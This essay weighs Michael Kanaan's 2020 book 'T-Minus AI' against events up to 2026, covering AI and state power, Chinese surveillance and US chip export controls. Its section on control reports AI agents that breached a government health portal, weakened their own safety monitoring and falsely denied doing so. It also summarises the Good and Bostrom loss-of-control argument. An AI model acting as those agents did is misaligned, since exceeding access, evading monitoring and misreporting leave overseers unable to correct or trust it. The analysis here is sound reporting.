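# Michael Kanaan's "T-Minus AI" (2020): its predictions about AI and national power, checked in 2026

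## The book, its author and the claims that can be checked

Michael Kanaan's *T-Minus AI* (2020) is a popular book about artificial intelligence (AI) and the balance of power between states. Kanaan, a serving US Air Force officer who had helped write the service's AI strategy, wrote it for readers without technical training. He argued that AI had become a contest for global power, that the governments of China and Russia had understood this before the American public did, and that democracies had to respond without copying them. BenBella Books published the book on 25 August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Several of the dates Kanaan mentions have passed, so a reader in December 2026 can check many of his claims against events.

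### An intelligence officer's way into AI

Kanaan came to AI through intelligence work. "I'm not a computer scientist," he said in *The Language of AI with Michael Kanaan* (2020), an episode of the US Army podcast The Convergence. His first post after the Air Force Academy was at the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, where he commanded a mission that flew a hyperspectral sensor over the Middle East. Such a sensor records hundreds of bands of colour, compared with the three that the human eye sees. Materials reflect these bands in different patterns, so analysts can pick out explosives that the eye would miss. In 12 Geniuses' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence with Michael Kanaan*, a podcast episode from late 2020, Kanaan recalled that about 16 people flew the aircraft, moved the camera and did the analysis, sometimes with only minutes or seconds to warn a convoy. He credited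 the mission with taking 37 tonnes of explosives off the battlefield and saving 2,500 lives. The team wondered afterwards how much sooner it could have given each warning.

In 2015 and 2016 Kanaan headed target development in the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS), according to Downtown Publications' *Michael Kanaan* (2024), a profile in a magazine from his home town. The technology news site VentureBeat noted in an interview with him about the book that he was also a founding member of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone footage.

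Sources differ on Kanaan's title at the Pentagon. CSIS's *Online Event*, the think tank's notice for a talk on the book, describes him as the Air Force's "first chairperson" of AI, while other sources describe him as co-chair. Inside Defense reported in December 2018 that the Air Force had just set up a team to write an AI strategy for the whole service, with Kanaan as one of three co-chairs, so "chairperson" is a generous description. The Air Force released the strategy in September 2019.

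From January 2020, Kanaan was director of operations at the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator, a research partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His job included AI education for the workforce. The Air Force planned to invest about $15 million a year in the accelerator and support at least ten projects, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT and U.S. Air Force sign agreement to launch AI Accelerator*.

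All this gave him a close view of how an armed force adopts a new technology, and it made him an advocate for AI, first inside the Air Force and then in public. In Accenture Federal Services' 2019 podcast *Exploring AI in Government*, he called getting AI right "existential" for the Air Force, by which he meant that the service's relevance was at stake.

### What the book contains

Jacob Choi, an Australian Army officer who reviewed the book for Grounded Curiosity, thought it suited people in national security who often hear about AI but don't really know what it is. The reviewer in Route Fifty's *Do you really understand AI?* had government decision-makers in mind and recommended the book to laymen. Both reviewers describe the book as a primer that ends with a political argument.

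Kanaan divides the book into three parts. "The Evolution of Intelligence" covers human prehistory to the first computers, including Alan Turing and the German Enigma cipher. "Twenty-First-Century Computing and AI" explains neural networks, the learning programs behind most modern AI, and describes two famous machine victories over human champions, one at chess and one at the Chinese board game Go. The last part, "The Sovereign State of AI", has a chapter on China and one on Russia, and then contrasts their policies with those of the United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Canada. Choi judged this part the most important for his colleagues, and it contains most of the claims that can be checked.

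Kanaan's point is that the countdown in his title has already ended, as both Choi and the interviewer in OODA Loop's *Michael Kanaan, Author of T-Minus AI Discusses Artificial Intelligence and Global Power* (2020) observed. The title is therefore not a forecast, although it sounds like one because "T-minus" belongs to the countdown before a rocket launch.

In 2021 the book won Kanaan the gold medal for technology at the Axiom Business Book Awards. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the astronomer Martin Rees were among those who praised it before publication. Such praise is poor evidence of accuracy. Neither Choi nor the Route Fifty reviewer tested a prediction, and in September 2020 hardly any could be checked yet. Choi recommended the book partly because the American defence community would read it and be influenced by its ideas.

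Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as recognising faces, and is useless outside it. General AI is a system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions, code and act through software. In the 12 Geniuses interview, Kanaan described AI modestly, as applications that analyse data and make predictions "without any overall guidance from us".

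### From data to power

Kanaan told VentureBeat that his "central premise" was a loop in which more data makes AI applications better, better applications serve their users better, and those users supply new data.

A government that can direct both data and industry should then complete this loop faster than one that cannot. In *Hitting the books*, a passage from the China chapter that Engadget printed, Kanaan (2020) describes China as having no true separation between the public and private sectors. Large technology companies must have Communist Party committees, and the law requires every company to cooperate with the state's intelligence network. He also describes a scheme in which the state helps fund a company and lets it take most of the profit, and the company reinvests.

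VentureBeat's interviewer reasonably asked why a state's facial recognition products should succeed abroad if it uses the technology to subjugate people and so has little need for accuracy. Kanaan conceded that an algorithm from one Chinese city would not perform well in a completely new place without retraining. But he said China gains practice in running AI at scale, along with the cameras and the underlying cloud computing. This claim needs different evidence from the one about data, because a country could collect more data than anyone and still learn little about selling or running AI elsewhere.

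Kanaan's argument also requires that a lead in AI turn into power. In the Accenture podcast he compared AI to the stirrup, the rifle, the aeroplane and the internet, and argued that whoever uses such a technology best gains a strategic advantage. The book adds that a country can gain power by making others depend on its technology. Kanaan compares China's export of 5G telephone networks to Britain's Stamp Act of 1765, which required American colonists to print most documents on paper from London. He says the countries buying these networks have no other supplier and will come to rely on a foreign one. Russia, he says, lacks the advantages of richer states and takes the cheaper approach of using AI in weapons and disinformation to offset them.

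Kanaan told VentureBeat that democracies must wake up, but added, "let's stop trying to out-China China". He said they should do what they do best, which for him meant having governments that answer to their people and try to fix their mistakes. He was just as firm that the United States had to lead. At a conference in December 2019, MeriTalk reported, he warned that regimes with conflicting intentions would otherwise take charge.

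The two demands conflict. If state control of data and industry brings a decisive lead, a democracy that refuses such control needs another source of strength. In the AI Magazine interview *Michael Kanaan*, Kanaan proposed the old American partnership of government, universities and industry, which he credited with bringing the internet into people's homes. Much of his argument depends on whether that partnership can match a state-directed economy.

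### Putin's remark and the Sputnik comparison

Kanaan opens the book before dawn on Friday, 1 September 2017. He has flown overnight from San Francisco to Washington to brief Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the Air Force's most senior intelligence officer, on agreements with two Silicon Valley AI companies. As he leaves the airport, she texts him, "See Putin comments re AI." An hour earlier, the Russian president had told a televised symposium that AI was the future of all humankind and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the ..." Kanaan hears a radio report that an asteroid three miles wide is passing the Earth that morning, and thinks it a perfect metaphor. He tells his driver to go to the Pentagon.

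Kanaan reads Putin's remark as a message to other statesmen, and he agrees with it ("And he's right"). China had published its national AI plan only a month before, and Kanaan thought Putin's words removed any doubt about what the plan meant. He also claims that the remark gave governments and companies everywhere the final push to take AI seriously. That is hard to reconcile with his own book, in which China, the European Union, Britain, Canada and the Saudis already know how much is at stake. The remark was widely quoted, but that does not show that it changed any budgets.

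The comparison with Sputnik is more important to Kanaan's argument. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, a 184-pound sphere that passed over the US mainland on each orbit, as a blogger retells the passage in Reimagining the Future's *Artificial Intelligence And The Pursuit Of Global Power*. A "Sputnik moment" has since come to mean an event that shocks a country into a national effort to match a rival's technology. Kanaan insists that Americans were afraid of missiles, though the shock is usually remembered as one about space. A rocket that could lift a satellite could also deliver a weapon to a country that had thought itself protected by its geography. "It was the first iteration of a functional ICBM," he told VentureBeat, meaning an intercontinental ballistic missile. Both American parties backed the response, which included the National Defense Education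 Act of 1958, and Americans landed on the moon twelve years after Sputnik.

He argued that China and Russia had already had a Sputnik moment with AI, China when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 and Russia when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. In each case a computer had taken "a pillar" of the national culture. The parallel is weak by Kanaan's own account of 1957, because he finds a material fear in the reaction to Sputnik, and a board game put nobody's territory in danger. He conceded that Deep Blue was arguably not machine learning, and he offered VentureBeat no evidence that the match changed Russian policy. His point about the United States did not depend on the parallel. He thought the country had not yet had its shock and should not count on rising to one, since it had done so only three or four times, too few to make a pattern.

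He told VentureBeat that he deliberately kept the word "race" out of the title because his subject was the pursuit of power. He is less careful in the book, where he describes "an unmistakable race" that takes shape and quickens "to a full sprint". A year before publication, he had also compared the AI race to the space race in a speech at an Air Force ball, according to the caption in Sherwood (2019), *Future of the Air Force and Goodfellow*. If the subject is power rather than just a race, one should check what the leading country has gained from its lead, as well as which country is ahead.

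### Sorting the claims

Only some of Kanaan's statements about the future are his own forecasts. In the 12 Geniuses interview, he expected the question "What is real?", raised by computer-generated text and video, to underlie many of the coming generation's problems. His doubt that machines would ever take control of humanity is another forecast.

Many of the dated figures in the China chapter are projections that Kanaan repeats from other people. He writes that China had more than 200 million surveillance cameras in 2018 and that the total "is projected" to pass 400 million by 2021. He does not name the forecaster in that passage. If such a figure proves wrong, the forecaster is primarily responsible, though Kanaan chose to print it.

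When Kanaan reports another state's plan, a reader can check both whether he described it accurately and whether the state achieved its goal. For example, China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 (the 2017 plan) set a goal of world leadership by 2030. If China misses that goal, Kanaan's description of the plan could still be accurate.

Warnings are usually conditional. For example, the warning that other regimes will take charge if America does not lead can't be tested if America does lead. The book also makes recommendations, such as the one Route Fifty's reviewer quotes, that democracies must work, separately and together, to ensure that AI respects their citizens' rights and freedoms. A recommendation is neither true nor false, but we can check whether governments followed it.

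Interview answers call for more allowance than printed sentences, because Kanaan gave them in conversation. The same five verdicts serve for both:

- Held: events matched the claim in substance, by its date if it had one.
- Partly held: one part of the claim came true and another did not.
- Failed: the date passed without the event, or events went the other way.
- Not yet due: the date lies beyond December 2026.
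- Too vague to score: no agreed observation could settle it.

The last verdict is for claims too vague to check, such as "Everything will change." Kanaan writes this after supposing that AI "causes or contributes to" a shift in power from West to East. He gives no date and no measure of power, and "contributes to" would cover even the smallest influence. A single unchanged thing would refute "everything" if it were taken literally, but no reader will take it that way. Two people could agree on every fact about the world in 2026 and still disagree about whether he was right. He was more specific in the 12 Geniuses interview. Asked for the negative outlook for 2031, he hoped that repressive technologies would stay at around 20 per cent of the world market and not come to dominate 60 per cent. Checking this would still require deciding which products are repressive.

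## Narrow tools, language models and the fear of losing control

Kanaan liked to explain AI through household objects. When 12 Geniuses asked him for a definition at the end of 2020, he said he would like to fetch a hammer or the microwave from his kitchen. People who could never build these things use them well, and can also do damage with them, on purpose or by accident. He then compared AI to a flashlight, because it picks out patterns that people have overlooked in their data about the world. Programmers once had to write the rules that led from an input to an output, but newer programs learn such rules from examples.

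A program of this kind depends on the examples it learns from. Kanaan said AI would not serve people missing from its data, and he did not want an Alexa at home that had learned only from white Southern gentlemen or Northern Californians. He also thought people misunderstood each other when they talked about AI. In his conversation with OODA Loop, he offered the mnemonic CATS as a reminder that someone who mentions AI may mean a concept, an application or a technique.

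In the AI Magazine interview, Kanaan said he expected people to come to see AI as "equivalent to electricity in our lives". He gave VentureBeat mostly everyday examples: AI chose the advertisements and search results that Americans saw, drove their retirement accounts and, in his opinion, had partly ruined baseball. He thought this was already enough to change society. He told 12 Geniuses that even "if nothing were to change", the AI of 2020 would "profoundly impact us for decades to come".

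The Air Force describes a decision as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Kanaan, who said that "creativity comes from us", wanted machines to speed up the first two steps and leave deciding and acting to people, in business as well as in war. He gave the example of a young lawyer searching ten million pages of case law for a precedent, which he considered a job for a machine.

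The book separates narrow from general AI and, according to Route Fifty, discusses the risks of each. A machine-generated summary on SoBrief quotes the book's description of narrow AI as very capable at its job and "just incompetent at anything beyond it". This description fit nearly every system in use in 2020, and Kanaan had historical reasons to be cautious about broader AI. The book recounts two "AI winters", one in the late 1970s and one around 1990, when progress all but stopped and investors withdrew.

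### One model, many jobs

OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, three months before the book came out. Users found that although GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, it could also translate, summarise or answer questions if they described the task or showed it a few examples. This range of tasks made it hard to place in Kanaan's scheme.

Kanaan knew about GPT-3 and praised OpenAI for releasing it slowly. But when he named the leading developments in machine learning for 12 Geniuses, he chose programs that played the video games StarCraft II and Dota. These were narrow programs, each able to play only one game. They had learned by reinforcement, trying many actions and keeping those that earned a reward. Reinforcement learning remained important, largely because companies began to use it to train language models.

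ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by early 2023 language models were "taking the world by storm", as Discover's *The Year of the AI Conversation* put it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, dates the advances in narrow AI to the past decade and those in general-purpose AI to the last several years. Companies then turned the models into agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Agents therefore do some of the deciding and acting that Kanaan had reserved for people.

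Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 models in the autumn of 2026 show how far one family of models now reaches:

- In theoretical physics, GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations, as Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) found in *TheoPhysEval*. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less.
- In robotics, GPT-6.2 Astra steered a simulated humanoid through ten kinds of task and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*
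- In biology, GPT-6.2 designed new proteins, and about 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets in the laboratory, UA.News (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

The robot result is well short of reliable, and the protein work needed help from narrow systems, but no narrow system could have attempted all three tasks. A newly designed protein also fits Kanaan's description of human creativity. He told 12 Geniuses that humans are special because they create things that would not exist in nature on their own, such as aspirin.

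The picture of AI as a set of narrow tools failed as a guide to the years after 2020. Kanaan was right that the systems of his day found patterns in data, and language models do this too. But the assumption that a system built this way would stay useless outside one kind of task was wrong. Whether language models count as General AI depends on the definition. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement about general AI and complains that definitions run from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. If General AI means a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can, the GPT-6 models are at least close.

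Kanaan's practical point held up better. He argued that governments and citizens should take AI seriously without waiting for a machine that thinks like a person. The narrow systems he listed already influenced what people read and bought, and the Chinese state was already using face recognition against the Uyghurs. AI kept advancing after 2020, so nobody can test what would have happened had it stood still.

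### Two statements on control

Kanaan made two statements about machines and control, and the later one goes further. In the book, he says the first common misperception about AI is that it is "unavoidably destined" to acquire "its own consciousness and its own autonomous, evil intent". He blames science fiction, though he is a fan of it. Route Fifty's reviewer quotes a similar passage, in which Kanaan denies that there is an "unavoidable endgame" and says the main concern is how humans use their machines. In both passages he denies only that disaster is inevitable, so a reader could agree with him and still think it likely.

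The second statement comes from the 12 Geniuses interview. The host called the idea that AI would take over the world and control people a misconception. Kanaan agreed, and said, "If we ever even get there, which I highly doubt". He added that with a fire at the door, he was not worried about more distant dangers. It isn't clear whether he doubted that AI would ever take control or that it would ever become capable enough for the question to arise. The second doubt has become harder to defend since 2020, but whether AI will ever take control is still an open question.

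In the film plots that Kanaan describes, the assumptions are that an intelligent machine is conscious, that a conscious machine wants to destroy people, and that people are too weak to stop it. He was right to reject the first assumption. GPT-6 Astra can do a physicist's calculation whether or not it is conscious, and people can check its answers without settling that question.

But if a machine can be intelligent without being conscious, it can be dangerous without being conscious too. The usual argument for loss of control does not need a conscious or malicious machine. Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) draw on its two best-known sources, the mathematician Irving J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and so leave human ability far behind. Bostrom added an account of what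 such a machine might do. In outline:

1. How capable a system is does not determine its goal. A very able system could pursue almost anything.
2. Developers train a system on examples and rewards, so it may end up with a goal that they did not intend.
3. Most goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has more resources and avoids interference.
4. If the system is more capable than the people who try to correct it, they may fail.

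*2001: A Space Odyssey*, one of the films on Kanaan's list, fits this argument better than it fits his description. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, the computer HAL was not built to be evil, but it turns on the crew after receiving conflicting orders about secrecy.

Kanaan also discusses a real case that illustrates the second step. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to talk on Twitter like a 19-year-old American girl. Users sent it racist and sexual abuse, and within hours Tay was producing racist abuse of its own. Kanaan fairly called Tay a mirror of the people who wrote to it, but it also did something its makers neither intended nor foresaw. The episode ended harmlessly because Tay could only post messages and Microsoft could switch it off.

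Agents can do more than Tay could. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one incident, an agent breached an Australian government portal for health insurance data. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

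ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. This looks like the third step of the argument, in which an AI avoids interference, but the evidence for a hidden goal is thin. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent with their task, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. In an undated episode of the podcast Pondering AI, Kanaan argued that explainability is overrated. That view is easier to accept for a program that sorts pictures than for an agent with access to its own monitoring.

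Kanaan's doubt about the fourth step still has good support. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review supports Kanaan for 2026, but that support weakens as models improve, because it depends on their limited capabilities.

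In his favour, no AI system has taken control of humanity, and the harms so far have come largely from people's use of AI, as he said they would. For example, police chose to use face recognition on the Uyghurs. The agents' misbehaviour is the exception, but its direct effects have been small.

The book's statement has held, because nothing since 2020 suggests that AI must become conscious and evil. But it addresses only the fear shown in films, not the more serious argument. The interview statement is still unresolved. Kanaan set no date for "ever", so a takeover could disprove it, but it can't be conclusively confirmed however many years pass without one.

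### Machine-written propaganda

Disinformation was one danger of language models that Kanaan took seriously from the start. When VentureBeat asked him how Russia used AI to influence elections, he said that the Russian state openly treats disinformation as part of national defence, and that programs like GPT would give it much broader reach. He pointed out that the programs already made only small mistakes, such as a misplaced comma, which most readers do not notice. He would not say whether Russian campaigns had any effect ("I make no calls on this").

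Kanaan was right about language models' writing. NYUAD Institute's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Democracy?* (2025) describes a US experiment showing that language models could produce highly persuasive propaganda with limited effort. This finding goes further than Kanaan's point about grammar, because fluent text is not always persuasive.

He was also right that Russia would use the technology. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators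 invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

The evidence on reach is more mixed. The campaigns got furthest where the operators had also set up an institute or persuaded editors to print an article. Comments, the easiest thing to produce in bulk, had the least reach. This suggests that getting people to read propaganda is harder than writing it, and that language models help less with finding readers. But OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service. A state that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no record there, so the public cases may not be typical. Kanaan's warning was partly right, since Russia did adopt the tool, but these cases do not show the great increase in reach that he expected.

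It is too early to judge Kanaan's forecast that the question "What is real?" would trouble a whole generation, but the early signs favour him. Quoting the philosopher Hannah Arendt, he told VentureBeat that a people that can no longer believe anything loses its capacity to act, think and judge. On this view, a fake does harm even when it fools no one, because it gives people a reason to doubt what is genuine. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* describes politicians who dismissed real recordings as AI-generated, and other recordings that experts could not confirm as real or fake. A second American experiment described in the NYUAD Institute talk found that AI-generated campaign videos would erode faith in elections. Most voters, however, would not punish a politician who used a fake video to attack an opponent.

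### What Kanaan has said since

In April 2024, nearly a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, Kanaan told Downtown Publications that "AI is essentially pattern recognition". He was by then a major at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. He was recalling the progress of image recognition in 2011, so the remark may not reflect his opinion of newer models. It is still a defensible description of how a language model learns, but we can't infer from it how much such a model can do.

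In the same interview he named deepfakes and generative AI as his main fear, and expected that "particularly within this year" everyone would struggle to tell what is real. This was more urgent than his 2020 forecast, but it is too vague to score because he did not say what would count as struggling. "Everyone" would also be hard to meet if taken literally. His remedy was still education, along with better internet access for those who lack it.

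He does not appear to have publicly revised either of his statements on control. His profile at the booking agency All American Speakers, last updated in March 2025, advertises a talk in which he tells companies to put AI at the core of their strategy. It describes AI as a journey of continuous learning, much as he described it to VentureBeat in 2020, and does not mention loss of control.

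## China's lead: the 2017 plan, surveillance data and US chip controls

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its AI plan in July 2017, and Kanaan summarizes it in the first pages of his book. He describes a plan for China to match the highest level of AI anywhere by 2020. By 2025 it would hold "a verifiable lead over all countries" in core technologies, including voice and visual recognition, and by 2030 it would dominate every field of AI.

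The Chinese text sets a more modest goal for 2025 than Kanaan does. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists, gives the goal as "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level". Several countries can share a world-leading level, and "some" allows the government to choose afterwards which technologies to count. The 2025 goals do not include voice and visual recognition. The State Council listed these as existing strengths and said that China already led the world in both. Kanaan seems to have turned this claim about 2017 into a target for 2025. He is closer to the original on 2020 and 2030.

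| Year | Kanaan's summary | The plan in translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Match the highest level anywhere: partly held | Be "in step with globally advanced levels": partly held |
| 2025 | Lead all countries in core technologies: failed | Reach a world-leading level in some technologies: held |
| 2030 | Dominate all fields: not yet due | Reach world-leading levels and be the main centre of AI innovation: not yet due |

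In 2020 Chinese companies were among the best in the world at face recognition, but China had no language model to match GPT-3. Face recognition is a fair test for 2025 because Kanaan named it. The US standards agency NIST runs a continuing trial of programs submitted by companies, measuring how often each fails to find the right person among millions of photographs. In 2025 the Chinese firms SenseTime and CloudWalk ranked near the top, alongside NEC of Japan and Idemia of France, so China was among the world leaders but not ahead of every other country. However, the trial measures accuracy on NIST's photographs, not experience in running large systems, which Kanaan thought was China's main advantage.

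The result is similar for language models. China was ahead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but behind overall. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146. OpenAI scored 141 with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 154 with its closed model GPT-5.2.

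### Cameras and social credit

The projection that China would have more than 400 million surveillance cameras by 2021 was very probably correct. Nobody publishes a count, but the market research firm IHS Markit expected China to have over half of the world's billion cameras by the end of that year. Such totals include cameras in shops and homes, so the number is better supported than Kanaan's description of a network linked directly to local governments and the police. In late 2020, he told 12 Geniuses that China already had a camera for every three people.

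The other projection failed. In the passage Engadget printed, Kanaan writes that an AI-powered "social credit system" was expected to be unified and fully working by 2022, and to cover all 1.4 billion people in China. It would compute each citizen's trustworthiness from purchases, online activity and behaviour such as littering or arguing with a spouse.

China's social credit system became a loose collection of government records and blacklists, not a national score for citizens. Much of it concerns whether companies obey regulations. The courts run the best-known blacklist, which names people who can comply with a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, but refuse to. They can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, so Kanaan was right about that penalty. A few places did try scoring residents. The city of Rongcheng, for example, started each resident at 1,000 points and added or deducted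 points for behaviour. But from the end of 2020 the central government restricted what local officials could record and punish. Most of the system runs on ordinary databases and paperwork, with little AI.

The wider warning has held up much better, because the Chinese state extended its control without a score. In September 2025 live microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes a man who joked about this to a colleague on the messaging app WeChat. The message stayed on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Law, an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist, is not a neutral observer, but he reports that a second user tried the same phrase and got the same result. WeChat and other platforms now use AI to scan text, pictures and video in real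 time, and leave doubtful cases to human censors.

The police also have new tools. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025) describes "city brains", which combine data streams from across a city and may help the authorities stop protests before they begin.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Kanaan told 12 Geniuses that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, a figure that matches a 2019 survey by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He said the companies offered loans with their sales pitches, which pushed countries to buy more. Weber's evidence supports Kanaan, since even very poor states such as Zimbabwe and Uganda found the money for equipment that some analysts thought at the time would be too expensive for most governments. Chinese sellers also offer free trials and subsidised prices, and Ecuador paid in oil.

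They also supply know-how. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped officials get into the phones of opposition politicians after the officials had failed on their own. Weber also cites research finding that China's exports of AI surveillance go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, and that these governments are more likely to buy during unrest. This suggests that the buyers want the technology for their own reasons and China is not simply pressing it on them. Weber argues that Beijing still gains, because autocrats who survive tend to be friendlier to it. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of these governments' other ties to China.

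Kanaan's loop also requires that exports improve Chinese AI. He spoke of a "circular effect" that informs the Communist Party and gives it experience. He argued that someone who makes a bunny face on TikTok is training an algorithm that the party can use against minorities. Weber concludes from China's intelligence law that data Chinese products collect overseas is effectively available to the state. But neither Kanaan nor Weber shows that data from Lusaka or Quito has made a Chinese system more accurate, so this part of the loop remains a reasonable suspicion.

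### Where the data loop breaks

Law describes how repression can also spoil a state's domestic data, which scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment censor themselves or write in puns and code words, so the censors' programs have few examples of real dissent to learn from and get worse at recognising it. Posts from foreign platforms don't make up for this, partly because Chinese users write differently there. A repressive state may therefore lack the right data even if it cares a great deal about accuracy.

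Language models were a bigger problem for Kanaan's premise. GPT-3 learned mostly from web pages and books, and later models also learned from large amounts of public code. Street cameras don't produce this kind of data, and a company doesn't need an authoritarian government to collect public text. A weaker version of the loop still exists, since companies use customer feedback to improve their models, but a state's power to watch its citizens gives it little advantage in building language models.

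Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, became the scarce input instead. In 2017 the State Council had already listed high-end chips among the things China lacked, while counting "massive data resources" among its advantages. Neither the opening of Kanaan's book nor the China passage published in Engadget mentions chips, though other chapters may.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States. China has received about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, which is in Tennessee.

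### How the chip controls work

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and they require Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants produce advanced chips.

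BIS judged a chip by two numbers, and the licence requirement applied only if it reached both limits:

- Connection speed: how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second.
- Processing performance: trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. The limit was 4,800.

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection speed is exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400, kept the same processing performance and legally sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then modified its much more powerful H100 chip in a similar way to make the H800.

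In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre, so that companies could not get round the limit by combining many small, powerful chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368 (148 × 16), just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the new rule began. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data.

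The Trump administration then stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December it agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200, and in January 2026 BIS began to review H200 export applications case by case. Few sales seemed likely to follow, because the two governments' demands conflicted. Tom's Hardware reported that American conditions required Chinese customers to use the H200 only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Nvidia said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market.

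A Chinese company could still rent the chips it could not import. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts qualifying American-owned customers. After two weeks, it is too early to see any effect.

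### Have the controls worked?

The best evidence for the US chip controls is how little AI compute China can make for itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Memory is the main limit at first, but Epoch AI expects the weakness of Huawei's individual chips to matter more as Chinese factories make more memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The software for Chinese chips is also less reliable, which is one reason Epoch AI thought Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them.

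The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If so, a single decision in Washington to allow those sales could undo much of what the controls have achieved.

But the controls have not stopped smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Customs figures for servers also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

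The controls also push Chinese buyers towards Chinese suppliers, which Beijing wants. Some of the gap would exist without the controls, because Chinese AI companies have less money to spend. The six leading Chinese ones earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The controls have probably made China's shortage much worse, but the compute shares alone aren't enough to measure by how much.

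### DeepSeek and the Sputnik comparison

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 cost one-thirtieth as much as o1. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

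R1 is weak evidence for that conclusion because it shows little about what Chinese developers could do without American chips. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules, a loophole that BIS later closed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

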